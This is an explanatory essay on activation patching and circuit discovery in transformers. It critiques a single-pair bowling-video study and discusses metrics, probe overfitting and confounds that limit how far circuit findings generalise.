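# From one pair of inputs to a whole dataset: when circuit findings in neural networks generalise

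## Circuits, activation patching and minimal pairs

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. A typical finding is that a few parts of a network are responsible for one behaviour, such as finding the repeated name in a sentence or telling a bowling strike from a gutter ball. Researchers often identify these parts by running the network on two inputs that should differ in only one respect and looking for the internal activity that makes the outputs different. But two inputs usually differ in more than one respect, and the parts that matter for one pair may not matter for the next. How far a finding from one pair holds for other inputs depends on what the researchers compared and measured.

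### Components, connections and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small blocks of image in video. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the vectors at one token position, across the layers, the residual stream. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for people outside the field, describes it as the model's running state for that token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. A language model then converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

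Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. An MLP block works on each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. A component's activity, or activation, is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. Since every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, each has an edge to every later one, and even a small model has tens of thousands of edges.

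A circuit is a small subset of these components and edges. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation graph. Any subset meets that definition, so researchers who report a circuit also claim that it carries out some behaviour, which should survive when they disable everything else. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still a standard one to study, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one of the model's grammatical behaviours to 26 of these heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

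### Patching a single pair

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under study. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ only in the landmark. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this pair to describe the procedure, which takes three runs of the model.

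1. The clean run. The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activity of its components. The model's answer is "Paris".
2. The corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence. The answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run. The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrites the activity of one component with the activity saved from the clean run.

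If the answer in the third run moves towards "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. The researcher repeats the third run for every other component of interest. The input that supplies the activity is called the donor, and the input that receives it is called the recipient. Lincroft and colleagues changed the completion from "Rome" to "Paris" by copying only the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum sentence.

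Most patches have a partial effect, so researchers need a scale. The usual one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A restoration score then places the patched run between the other two:

score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

In an invented example, "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" has 10 in the clean run, a difference of 4. In the corrupted run, the logits are 9 and 12, a difference of −3. After the researcher patches one attention head, they are 11.5 and 11, a difference of 0.5. The score is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so patching this head closes half the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the difference from the clean run.

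Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability because components add to logits more or less directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead. A patch that only damages the model, leaving "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, gives a difference of 0. With the numbers above, that scores 3/7, or 0.43, nearly as high as the head that did something useful. They therefore advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

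The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activity is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can identify different components. Suppose component C produces the behaviour only when it receives signals from both A and B. Corrupting either signal breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both A and B. Restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising them one at a time finds neither. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

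Real networks contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the answer to the output only when a researcher has disabled the heads that normally do so. Corrupting the normal heads therefore understates their contribution. It can also be misleading to call a late component "sufficient" when it restores the whole answer, because its saved activity already contains the result of everything upstream and the recipient is still a sentence about where a landmark is.

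Minimal pairs are useful because they let a researcher study one step of a computation without understanding the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to which leader is named. It cannot find components that register that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because their activity is the same in both runs. A positive result only locates components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, and it doesn't show what happens on other kinds of input. The choice of the second input therefore determines much of what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues go further and write that it largely defines the task.

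### From one pair to a dataset

Earlier studies often probed a model with a single example. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) recount in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this gave little insight into how a model handles a task as a whole, and that researchers then moved to averaging over many examples. Language examples are easy to generate from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places or numbers that a short program can fill thousands of times. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

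Three such tasks have become standard, and most of the evidence on whether circuits generalise in language models comes from them. In indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied, the model has to name the person who receives something. Subject-verb agreement, which has been studied in language models for longer, requires a verb that matches a singular or plural subject. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. The corrupted inputs and measures below come from a later paper, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

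| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The second "John" becomes a third name, such as "Sally" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree with "keys" minus probability of verbs that do not |
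| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | The start year becomes 1701 | Probability of endings 42 to 99 minus probability of endings 00 to 41 |

The corrupted versions remove the reason for the original answer. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" leaves no repeated name, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. Changing the start year to 1701 makes almost any ending late enough, so there is no longer a reason to favour 42 and above.

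Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write out the step from pairs to datasets as a problem in statistics. For a component or edge e, a clean input x and a corrupted input x′, the per-pair effect is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x, with e left alone)

where Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. (This is the noising direction.) The quantity that a general claim needs is the average effect, the expected value of S over some distribution of pairs:

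μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Researchers can't run the whole distribution, so they estimate μ with the mean of S over the pairs in their dataset. The value of μ depends on the distribution they chose, including its templates. The per-pair effect is a random quantity that may vary a good deal from one input to the next.

To turn a list of average effects into a circuit, researchers apply one of several cut-offs. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. When they measured effects by logit difference, this rule found only one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified all three by slower, more manual work. Another common rule ranks all edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top few hundred. Ranking by plain score would drop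 the heads that consistently make the right answer less likely.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Exact patching takes two runs of the model for every edge and every pair, according to the formula of Méloux and colleagues. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a dataset of 1,000 pairs would need about 65 million runs, and GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching and removes edges whose corruption barely changes the output, which saves researchers' time more than computing time.

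Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the shortcut that made large datasets practical. It replaces the experiment with an estimate from the gradient, the slope of the output measure with respect to each activation:

EAP score = (corrupted activity − clean activity) × slope at the clean input

When an activity consists of many numbers, the method multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds up the products. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives all the slopes at once, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, average these scores over the pairs and keep the top k edges. Across three tasks, their method recovered previously known circuits better overall than ACDC did, even though its scores approximated exact patching poorly.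 On a task of completing Python documentation, the EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact patching scores (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of swapping one input's activations for the other's from the slope at a single point, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the slope there is close to zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope at several points on the straight line between the two inputs. Five points were enough in their experiments.

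### Faithfulness and overlap

Once a researcher has a circuit, there remains the question of whether it does what the claim requires. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is out of action. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean inputs, but give every edge outside the circuit its activity from the corrupted inputs. Then

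faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's performance on the clean inputs, b′ its performance on the corrupted inputs, and m the performance with only the circuit left clean. This is the restoration score again, applied to a whole circuit instead of a single component. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the corrupted run. Values above 1 are possible, and they are not good news: they can mean that the circuit has left out heads that normally hold the answer back. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

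By this measure, the approximate methods can find worse circuits than exact patching. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG avoided this failure. On IOI, measured by logit difference, both methods stalled at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8. Scores also depend on what counts as outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, rather than only the edges the algorithm had chosen, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

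To compare two circuits with each other, researchers mostly use the Jaccard index. For circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂ it is

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

or the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, about 0.33, which is lower than most people would guess from "half the edges are the same". Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones 0. The same formula works for components.

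High overlap between two circuits does not guarantee that one can replace the other. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems). The two had a Jaccard index of 0.58 over components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap score cannot explain both results, and they recommend measuring faithfulness separately.

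### Why single pairs persist

Averaging over a dataset is now normal practice for short sentences, but much less so when each input is large. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) used a single pair of bowling clips, citing the high dimensionality of video (roughly 3,100 tokens per clip) and the computation needed to patch individual components by hand at scale. The computation argument is weaker than it was, since gradient methods score every edge for a pair in three passes. Finding enough matched pairs seems the harder problem to solve. A program can change "keys" to "key" in a thousand sentences without changing anything else, but footage of a strike and a gutter ball with the same bowler, lane, lighting and camera angle is much harder to find.

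## The inference from one pair, tested on two bowling videos

Chereddy's two bowling clips make a good test case because the study has most of what a circuit claim usually rests on: a contrast between two inputs, a difference in internal activity, and a patching score for each component. The conclusion is also ambitious. In Chereddy's account, the attention blocks of a video transformer gather evidence about whether an action succeeded, and the MLP blocks compose this evidence into a representation of success. To get from one strike and one gutter ball to a claim of that kind takes six steps:

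1. The two inputs differ in the intended feature, and in nothing else that matters.
2. The difference in the network's internal activity reflects that feature.
3. Copying a component's activity from one run into the other restores the difference.
4. So the component carries the feature on this pair.
5. The network processes other inputs in the same way.
6. So the component carries the feature in general.

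Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. An experiment on a single pair can support the first three steps but gives no evidence for step 5.

### The study and its numbers

The network is a version of ViViT, a video transformer from Google, with 12 layers numbered 0 to 11. It was trained to sort clips into the 400 human actions of the Kinetics-400 dataset, which include bowling but don't distinguish bowling well from bowling badly. The model confidently labels both clips "bowling". For the gutter ball, the logit for "bowling" is 16.5, and the next highest, for "throwing ball", is only 6.4. Chereddy wanted to know whether the model nevertheless represents the outcome internally.

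The first attempt used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Chereddy trained it on the CLS token, an extra token whose final vector the model uses to choose a label. The probe distinguished the strike from the gutter ball with 100% accuracy at every layer, starting from layer 0.

Chereddy then subtracted the gutter run's activations from the strike run's and measured the length of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at each layer. The length was about 75 at layer 5 and rose to over 250 by the end. Chereddy calls this rise an amplification cascade and interprets it as the model building an abstract representation of success.

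In another experiment, removing the 10% of tokens ranked most important hardly changed the classification. The "bowling" logit fell by 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball.

The patching experiment copied the output of one block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. The score is the percentage of the layer-11 difference that the patch recovered.

| Layer | Attention block | MLP block | MLP minus attention |
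|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% | +5.8 |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% | +7.3 |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% | +5.5 |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% | +2.2 |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% | +4.4 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% | +14.2 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% | −4.2 |

The attention scores range from 38 to 54% and average 45.5%. The MLP scores range from 42 to 60% and average 50.5%, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The MLP block scores higher in six of the seven layers, and the attention block scores higher at layer 10. This is the causal evidence for the division of labour, and it seems thin. A recovery percentage also measures only how much a block changes the final activation, so a five-point gap does not show that one block gathers and the other composes.

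### Two clips with one label

The first premise requires the clips to match in everything relevant except the outcome. In an early draft of the study, Chereddy identifies the clips by their outcomes and shared label, but does not report matching the lane, the bowler or the camera. The draft also refers to "two distinct video files". A shared label is very weak matching, because Kinetics-400 uses the same label for every bowler and every bowling alley.

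Computer-generated videos can be matched much more closely. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one video obeys the laws of physics and the other breaks them, for instance when a cube turns into a cone. The two videos in a pair differ only at a single breakpoint frame, which is what "differ in one respect" would mean for video.

The second premise also has a problem, because the two bowling clips share a label. In the landmark example, the answers "Paris" and "Rome" differ, so the researcher can look for the internal differences that move the answer from one city to the other and ignore the rest. The model gives the same output for both bowling clips, so the researcher can't filter the differences this way. The patching experiment therefore targets the whole difference between the two runs at layer 11, which could include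 the effects of lighting. Nothing in the model's behaviour confirms that this difference is a "success signal".

The token-removal result does not show that the outcome circuit operates independently of the classification, because the experiment measured only the "bowling" logit. In the draft, Chereddy blanked out the region where the ball meets the pins in the strike clip, and the logit for the correct label rose slightly, from 16.69 to 16.83. Chereddy gives this result some weight, arguing that the outcome circuit must be independent because the model computes a strong outcome signal and the classification survives the loss of the salient tokens. But a bowling alley looks like a bowling alley with or without the ball, so one would expect this logit to survive whether the model represents the outcome redundantly, in one fragile place, or not at all. To learn about the outcome circuit, one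 would have to remove the tokens and then measure the outcome signal.

### Why the probe had to succeed

With only two videos, a probe will classify both correctly unless their activations are identical. Perfect accuracy from the first layer is therefore weak evidence that the model distinguishes strikes from gutter balls.

Call the activations a and b. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation x and compares it with a threshold. Take the difference a − b as the weights, and put the threshold at the value for the midpoint between the two activations. Then

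(a − b) · a − (a − b) · (a + b)/2 = |a − b|² / 2

which is positive, and the same calculation for b gives −|a − b|² / 2, which is negative. So the probe puts a on one side and b on the other. The proof uses nothing about bowling. It works just as well for two strikes, or for one clip and a slightly brighter copy of it.

Adding a few more videos doesn't change much. In a space with d dimensions, a linear probe can separate any d + 1 points in general position (with no special alignment), however they are labelled. ViViT's vectors have 768 entries, so a probe could perfectly fit 769 clips labelled by coin toss. With 1,538 clips, it could still fit half of all possible labellings. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only when it is measured on new videos from new scenes. Test activations taken from the same two files don't meet that condition.

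To the study's credit, Chereddy came to much the same view, calling the accuracy misleading and the probe a "fingerprint scanner" for pixel-level differences between the files. Chereddy therefore turned to activation differences and patching instead.

Probes give quite different results on closely matched videos. When Joseph and colleagues trained probes to tell possible from impossible videos, accuracy in the early layers was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It jumped to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers, and declined towards the output. Their networks were trained on a different task from ViViT, so the layers do not correspond one to one. Still, a probe can fail in the early layers when the videos share their surface detail and the distinction depends on what happens over time. The bowling probe succeeded at layer 0, which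 suggests that it used something simpler than change over time.

It doesn't prove it, though. Joseph and colleagues also found that speed and the size of an acceleration could be read from the first layers onwards, whereas the direction of motion became available only at the one-third mark. If the strike was a faster ball, an early layer could pick up a real difference between the two throws. But that difference would be in speed, and a slow ball can also be a strike.

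### Does growth in late layers rule out the background?

Chereddy grants that the clips differ in low-level ways from layer 0, but argues that the signal is abstract because the difference grows mainly from layer 5 onwards. On this argument, a difference in background texture should already be there at the start, and there would be no reason for later layers to amplify it. Chereddy withdraws the argument in the limitations section, accepting that the circuit may rely on features of this particular pair, such as background textures. That concession is right for two separate reasons.

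The first concerns the measure. In Chereddy's draft, subtracting one run from the other is supposed to filter out low-level noise. Subtraction removes what the two runs have in common. Everything in which they differ stays in, including lanes, clothes and camera positions, and the length of the result depends on the overall scale of the activations. If two activations both have length r, and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

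distance = 2r × sin(θ/2)

So the distance can grow because the clips become less alike (θ increases) or because all activations become longer (r increases). Suppose that at layer 5 both activations have length 100 and the angle between them is 44 degrees, which gives a distance of 75. At layer 11 both have length 500 and the angle has shrunk to 29 degrees. The distance is now 250, although the activations point in more similar directions. These lengths and angles are invented, but they reproduce the two distances in the study.

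We can expect r to grow because ViViT, like most current transformers, normalises what each block reads from the residual stream but adds the block's output back at full size. In the simplest case, each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the expected squared length of the sum is then L, so the length grows roughly as the square root of L. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the growth inevitable in this kind of architecture.

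The square-root rule alone would not account for the bowling result. Between layer 5 and layer 11, the number of layers that have written to the stream doubles from 6 to 12, so lengths should grow by a factor of about 1.4, which would take a difference of 75 only to 106, not 250. But the rule assumes that every layer writes equally large outputs, and in trained networks they don't. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* points out that a late layer has to write a long vector to have any effect on a vector that is already long. A rise from 75 to 250 over six layers needs growth of about 22% per layer. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth in transformers, including those for images, that often amounts to several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers, so a factor of 3.3 over half the network is unremarkable.

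The closest evidence to ViViT comes from image transformers. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, found that activation lengths rise steadily with depth for every type of token. They concluded that plain distances between layers could not show whether the model's representation was settling, so they rescaled every activation to length 1 and compared only directions. The directions did settle, and images of the same class ended up in the same region. The activations for two clips that a model confidently puts in the same class could well end up pointing in similar directions too, even as the distance between them grows.

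Given these measurements, one would expect an amplification cascade like ViViT's for almost any two different inputs, but none of the measurements is of ViViT itself, so they do not show that its cascade is an artefact. The easiest check would be to divide each layer's difference by the norm of the activations at that layer. A placebo pair, such as two strikes on different lanes, would be better, because it would show how much the difference grows from the scene alone.

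The other reason is that late layers also carry information about the background. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a video network's activity depends on static information, which is available in a single frame, and how much on dynamic information, which needs several frames. They made pairs of videos that shared only one of the two, and checked which pairs produced correlated activity. Shuffling a clip's frames kept its static content but destroyed the motion, while repainting a clip in a different visual style kept the motion but changed colours and textures. They tested networks, including transformers, that they had trained themselves or that came already trained on Kinetics-400. Most were heavily biased towards static information, including at the last layer before the output.

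A follow-up, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), traced the bias through the layers of a transformer that outlines objects in video. The static share rose from 36.2% at the first transformer layer to 38.3% at the last, and the dynamic share fell from 25.3% to 22.7%. These changes are small, but they are in the opposite direction from changes that would support the late-growth argument.

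"Static" is broader than "background" because it covers anything visible in a single frame, including ten pins lying on the floor. A network could therefore use static information and still respond to the outcome. The results do rule out inferring "not texture" from "late".

### What the recovery score measures

The patching experiment has to show that a component restores the difference. For sentences, the restoration score compares two logits, so each run gives a single number and "halfway back" has a clear meaning. Chereddy's target is a long list of numbers, and the score has to reduce it to a percentage. It does so as follows:

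recovery = (length of patched difference / length of target difference) × sign × 100%

The target difference is the strike run's activation at layer 11 minus the gutter run's. The patched difference is the patched gutter run's activation minus the ordinary gutter run's. The sign is that of their dot product, which is positive if the patch moved the gutter run's activation even slightly towards the strike run's, and negative if the patch moved it away.

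However, the formula uses the direction of the change only to set the sign of the score. Suppose that the target difference is (10, 0) and a patch produces a change of (1, 5). The patch has moved the activation 5 units sideways and only 1 of the 10 units towards the strike, or 10%. But the change has length √(1² + 5²) = 5.1, so the score is 51%. If the change were (−1, 5), the score would be −51%, so a difference of only 2 units along the target direction changes the score by 102 percentage points.

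The share along the target has a standard formula, which gives 10% for the example:

share = (patched difference · target difference) / (length of target difference)² × 100%

This share can never exceed the length ratio, so each score in the table is an upper limit. The layer-9 MLP block may have restored anything up to 58.7% of the target difference, and the attention block in the same layer anything up to 44.4%. The scores alone do not establish that the MLP block restored more.

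With 768 dimensions instead of two, far more directions are perpendicular to the target. Two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 in size. If a patch shifted the activation by half the target's length in an unrelated direction, it would typically score either 50% or −50%, while its share along the target would be about 2% or −2%.

The signs do provide some evidence, because all 14 are positive. If each patch had been equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 16,384. So the patches probably moved the gutter run towards the strike run. But we would expect copying activity out of the strike run to do that, however the two clips differ.

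The size of a change in activations is in any case a poor guide to its importance. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) disabled attention heads in V-JEPA, a video transformer, and compared how far removing each head shifted the activations with how much that head mattered for recognising actions. Right after the attention block, the size of the shift had almost no correlation with the head's importance rank (−0.05, where −1 would mean that the most important heads always cause the largest shifts). After the following MLP block, the correlation was still weak, at −0.21.

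The table's 14 scores add up to about 672%. Chereddy attributes this to redundancy, with many blocks each able to produce much of the signal. Redundancy would also explain why removing any one component has so little effect. This explanation is possible, but a total far above 100% can arise in at least two other ways.

The lengths of the blocks' contributions can add up to more than 100% of the target without any redundancy, because blocks can also move the stream sideways. The stream is a sum, so the target difference is the difference in the initial vectors plus the differences in what the blocks wrote. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses the same fact to measure what each layer of a language model contributes. Measured along the target, these direct contributions must add up to exactly 100%, but their lengths also include sideways movement that cancels out in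 the sum. Suppose three blocks contribute (4, 6), (3, −6) and (3, 0). The sum is (10, 0), and the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The lengths are 7.2, 6.7 and 3, which add up to 169% of the target. None of the three is redundant, since removing any of them would lose its share for good.

The other is a chain. Patching a block also changes everything downstream that uses its output, so the measured effect includes more than the block's direct contribution. If block A feeds B and B feeds C, patching any one of them may restore the entire difference. If all three do, their scores add up to 300%, even when each is a correct share along the target. The blocks are not redundant, however, because the chain fails if any one of them is broken.

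Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by noising as well as denoising. Copying one block's gutter activity into the strike run should do much less damage if other blocks can do the same job than if later blocks depend on it. Both tests would have to measure the share along the target instead of the length ratio. Without such results, redundancy is the least secure of the three explanations, because sideways movement and downstream effects are almost unavoidable in a network of this kind.

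The scores also changed a lot between the draft and the published study. In the draft, Chereddy reported that patching any MLP block from layer 4 onwards recovered over 100% of the signal, against 45 to 65% for attention, and concluded that each MLP block was sufficient to create the entire signal. The published MLP scores are about half as high and nearly the same as those for attention. Chereddy kept the claim that attention gathers and MLPs compose. If the draft used the same ratio of lengths, a score above 100% would mean that the patch moved the activation further than the distance between the two clips, so "recovery" would be a misleading name for it.

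MLP blocks may also score higher for a more general reason. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that in an image transformer the CLS token stays mostly unchanged in the first few layers and then changes rapidly, mainly through MLP blocks, while the tokens for image patches change most in the early layers. To the extent that the bowling scores reflect the CLS token, late growth and strong MLP effects would be normal for any input, regardless of whether it shows success or failure.

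Replacing the length ratio with the share along the target would fix the formula, but the target itself would still mix the outcome with the scene. Suppose the first number represents the outcome, the second represents the scene, and the target difference is (3, 9). A block that restores (0, 6) has carried over only scene information, yet its share along the target is 60% and its length ratio is 63%. So even a perfectly measured recovery would support only the claim that a block carries some of what distinguishes this strike clip from this gutter clip. Concluding that it carries the outcome requires the first two premises, and the study doesn't establish either of them.

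### From the bowling pair to other videos

Chereddy does not claim to have tested whether the finding holds for other inputs, and defends it as an existence proof of hidden representations. The proposals for further work are sensible. In the draft, Chereddy suggests repeating the analysis on a successful and a missed golf swing. In the published version, Chereddy instead proposes automated circuit discovery on a large sample from Kinetics-400. Somebody would first have to sort those clips into successes and failures, because the dataset labels the action but not its outcome.

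A golf pair would be a demanding test because a bowling strike, a holed putt and a successfully opened jar have little in common visually, and a network need not represent them all through one "success" feature. Joseph and colleagues tested a similar expectation, that a model recognises impossible motion by using its representation of the direction of motion. The two abilities emerged at the same depth and relied on some of the same attention heads, but the model stored them in almost perpendicular directions. The same components can thus take part in two tasks without carrying a common feature, and a patching result that only identifies components would not show the difference.

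The closest study using many videos is by Yang and colleagues, though it uses other networks and is not a follow-up to the bowling experiment. They took 500 clips of successful actions and 500 of unsuccessful ones, covering picking up, pouring out, attaching, tearing and opening. The unsuccessful clips show people failing at the action or only pretending to do it. They trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart on 720 of the clips and tested it on the other 280. A linear probe can trivially separate 720 points in the 1,024 dimensions of these networks, so only the accuracy they report, which is on the test clips, is informative.

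They ranked the 384 attention heads of each network by their importance for a different task, recognising which of ten actions a clip shows. They disabled a random quarter of the heads in each of 3,000 trials and scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials where it was disabled. Then they disabled the top or bottom quarter of the ranking and retrained the probe. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

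| Network | Action recognition, top quarter disabled | Outcome, top quarter disabled | Outcome, bottom quarter disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −19.3 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −11.8 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −16.1 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −6.1 | +3.2 |

In all four networks, the heads that matter for recognising the action also matter for telling success from failure. The smallest drop in accuracy, 6.1 points, corresponds to about 17 of the 280 test clips, and the largest to about 54. This overlap fits poorly with an outcome circuit that works independently of classification, although these networks learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, whereas ViViT learned to classify.

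The study also gives reason to doubt that scoring attention and MLP blocks separately can show how they divide the work. When Yang and colleagues switched off the MLP in a block of V-JEPA and ranked the block's attention heads again, some heads' ranks changed substantially. How much a head contributes depends on what the MLP after it does with its output. Scores for single heads also failed to predict the effect of disabling several at once. Disabling the quarter of heads that attend to the nearest parts of the image lowered the action recognition score by 43.6 points, whereas disabling the quarter that ranked highest individually lowered it by 34.3 points.

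## What else differs between two inputs

Two bowling clips can differ in many ways besides the outcome, but only some of these differences spoil a patching experiment. A feature is a confound for a particular component if its value differs between the donor and the recipient, and the component's activity carries that difference over in a way that changes the output measure. For example, the colour of the bowler's shirt is not a confound if the component does not respond to it, or if the response does not affect the measure.

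The choice of measure can therefore remove a confound. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names. Patching this head may change the logit of "Mary" a lot, but if the logit of "John" changes by the same amount, the logit difference stays the same.

What counts as a confound also depends on the claim. In most strikes the ball rolls down the middle of the lane, but a ball can roll down the middle and still leave pins standing. The ball's path is therefore a confound if the claim is that a component carries the outcome, and the falling pins are a confound if the claim is that the component tracks the ball's path.

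### Three parts of one effect

Suppose that the recipient is a gutter ball in alley A and the donor is a strike in alley B. Write Y(f, s) for the output measure when the patched activity comes from a donor with outcome f in alley s. The recipient stays the same throughout. Y(gutter, A) is then the ordinary recipient run, since replacing a component's activity with its own changes nothing. The experiment measures

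effect = Y(strike, B) − Y(gutter, A)

This number is the sum of three parts:

- Feature part: F = Y(strike, A) − Y(gutter, A)
- Scene part: S = Y(gutter, B) − Y(gutter, A)
- Interaction: I = Y(strike, B) − Y(strike, A) − Y(gutter, B) + Y(gutter, A)

When we add the three lines, everything cancels except the two terms in the measured effect, so effect = F + S + I. The interaction, I, is how much the feature's effect changes when the donor's scene changes. A component that tracks a dark ball on a pale lane but loses it on a dark lane would have a large interaction.

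A single pair gives one equation with three unknowns, which are the effects of the feature, the scene and their interaction. A measured effect of 0.5 could come entirely from the feature (0.5, 0, 0), the scene (0, 0.5, 0) or the interaction (0, 0, 0.5), or from a mixture such as (0.8, −0.4, 0.1). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that unless the inputs differ in a controlled way, a patch may restore the score for an accidental reason. Separating the three effects requires a crossed design, which adds a strike in alley A and a gutter ball in alley B to measure Y(strike, A) and Y(gutter, B).

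If both clips come from alley A and match perfectly, the scene part and the interaction drop out, and the experiment measures F, the feature's effect with donors from alley A. With donors from alley B, the effect is Y(strike, B) − Y(gutter, B), which equals F + I, and the matched pair gives no information about I. Perfect matching therefore removes confounds but does not show that the result holds in another alley.

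### Accidental and systematic confounds

Averaging over many pairs reduces some confounds but not others. It reduces accidental confounds, which vary from pair to pair independently of the intended feature. For example, the strike may have the brighter lane in one pair and the gutter ball in the next. If the scene parts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, their mean over n independent pairs is typically about 0.4/√n in size, which is 0.4 for one pair and 0.04 for a hundred. The interaction does not have to average to zero, because F + I averaged over many donor scenes is the feature's average effect across those scenes, which is what we need to support a general claim.

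A systematic confound accompanies the intended feature throughout the dataset. Suppose that every strike comes from a televised tournament and every gutter ball from a phone video. If the outcome contributes 0.1 to the effect and the studio lighting contributes 0.3, the average settles at 0.4, and collecting more clips reduces the uncertainty around that figure without bringing it closer to 0.1.

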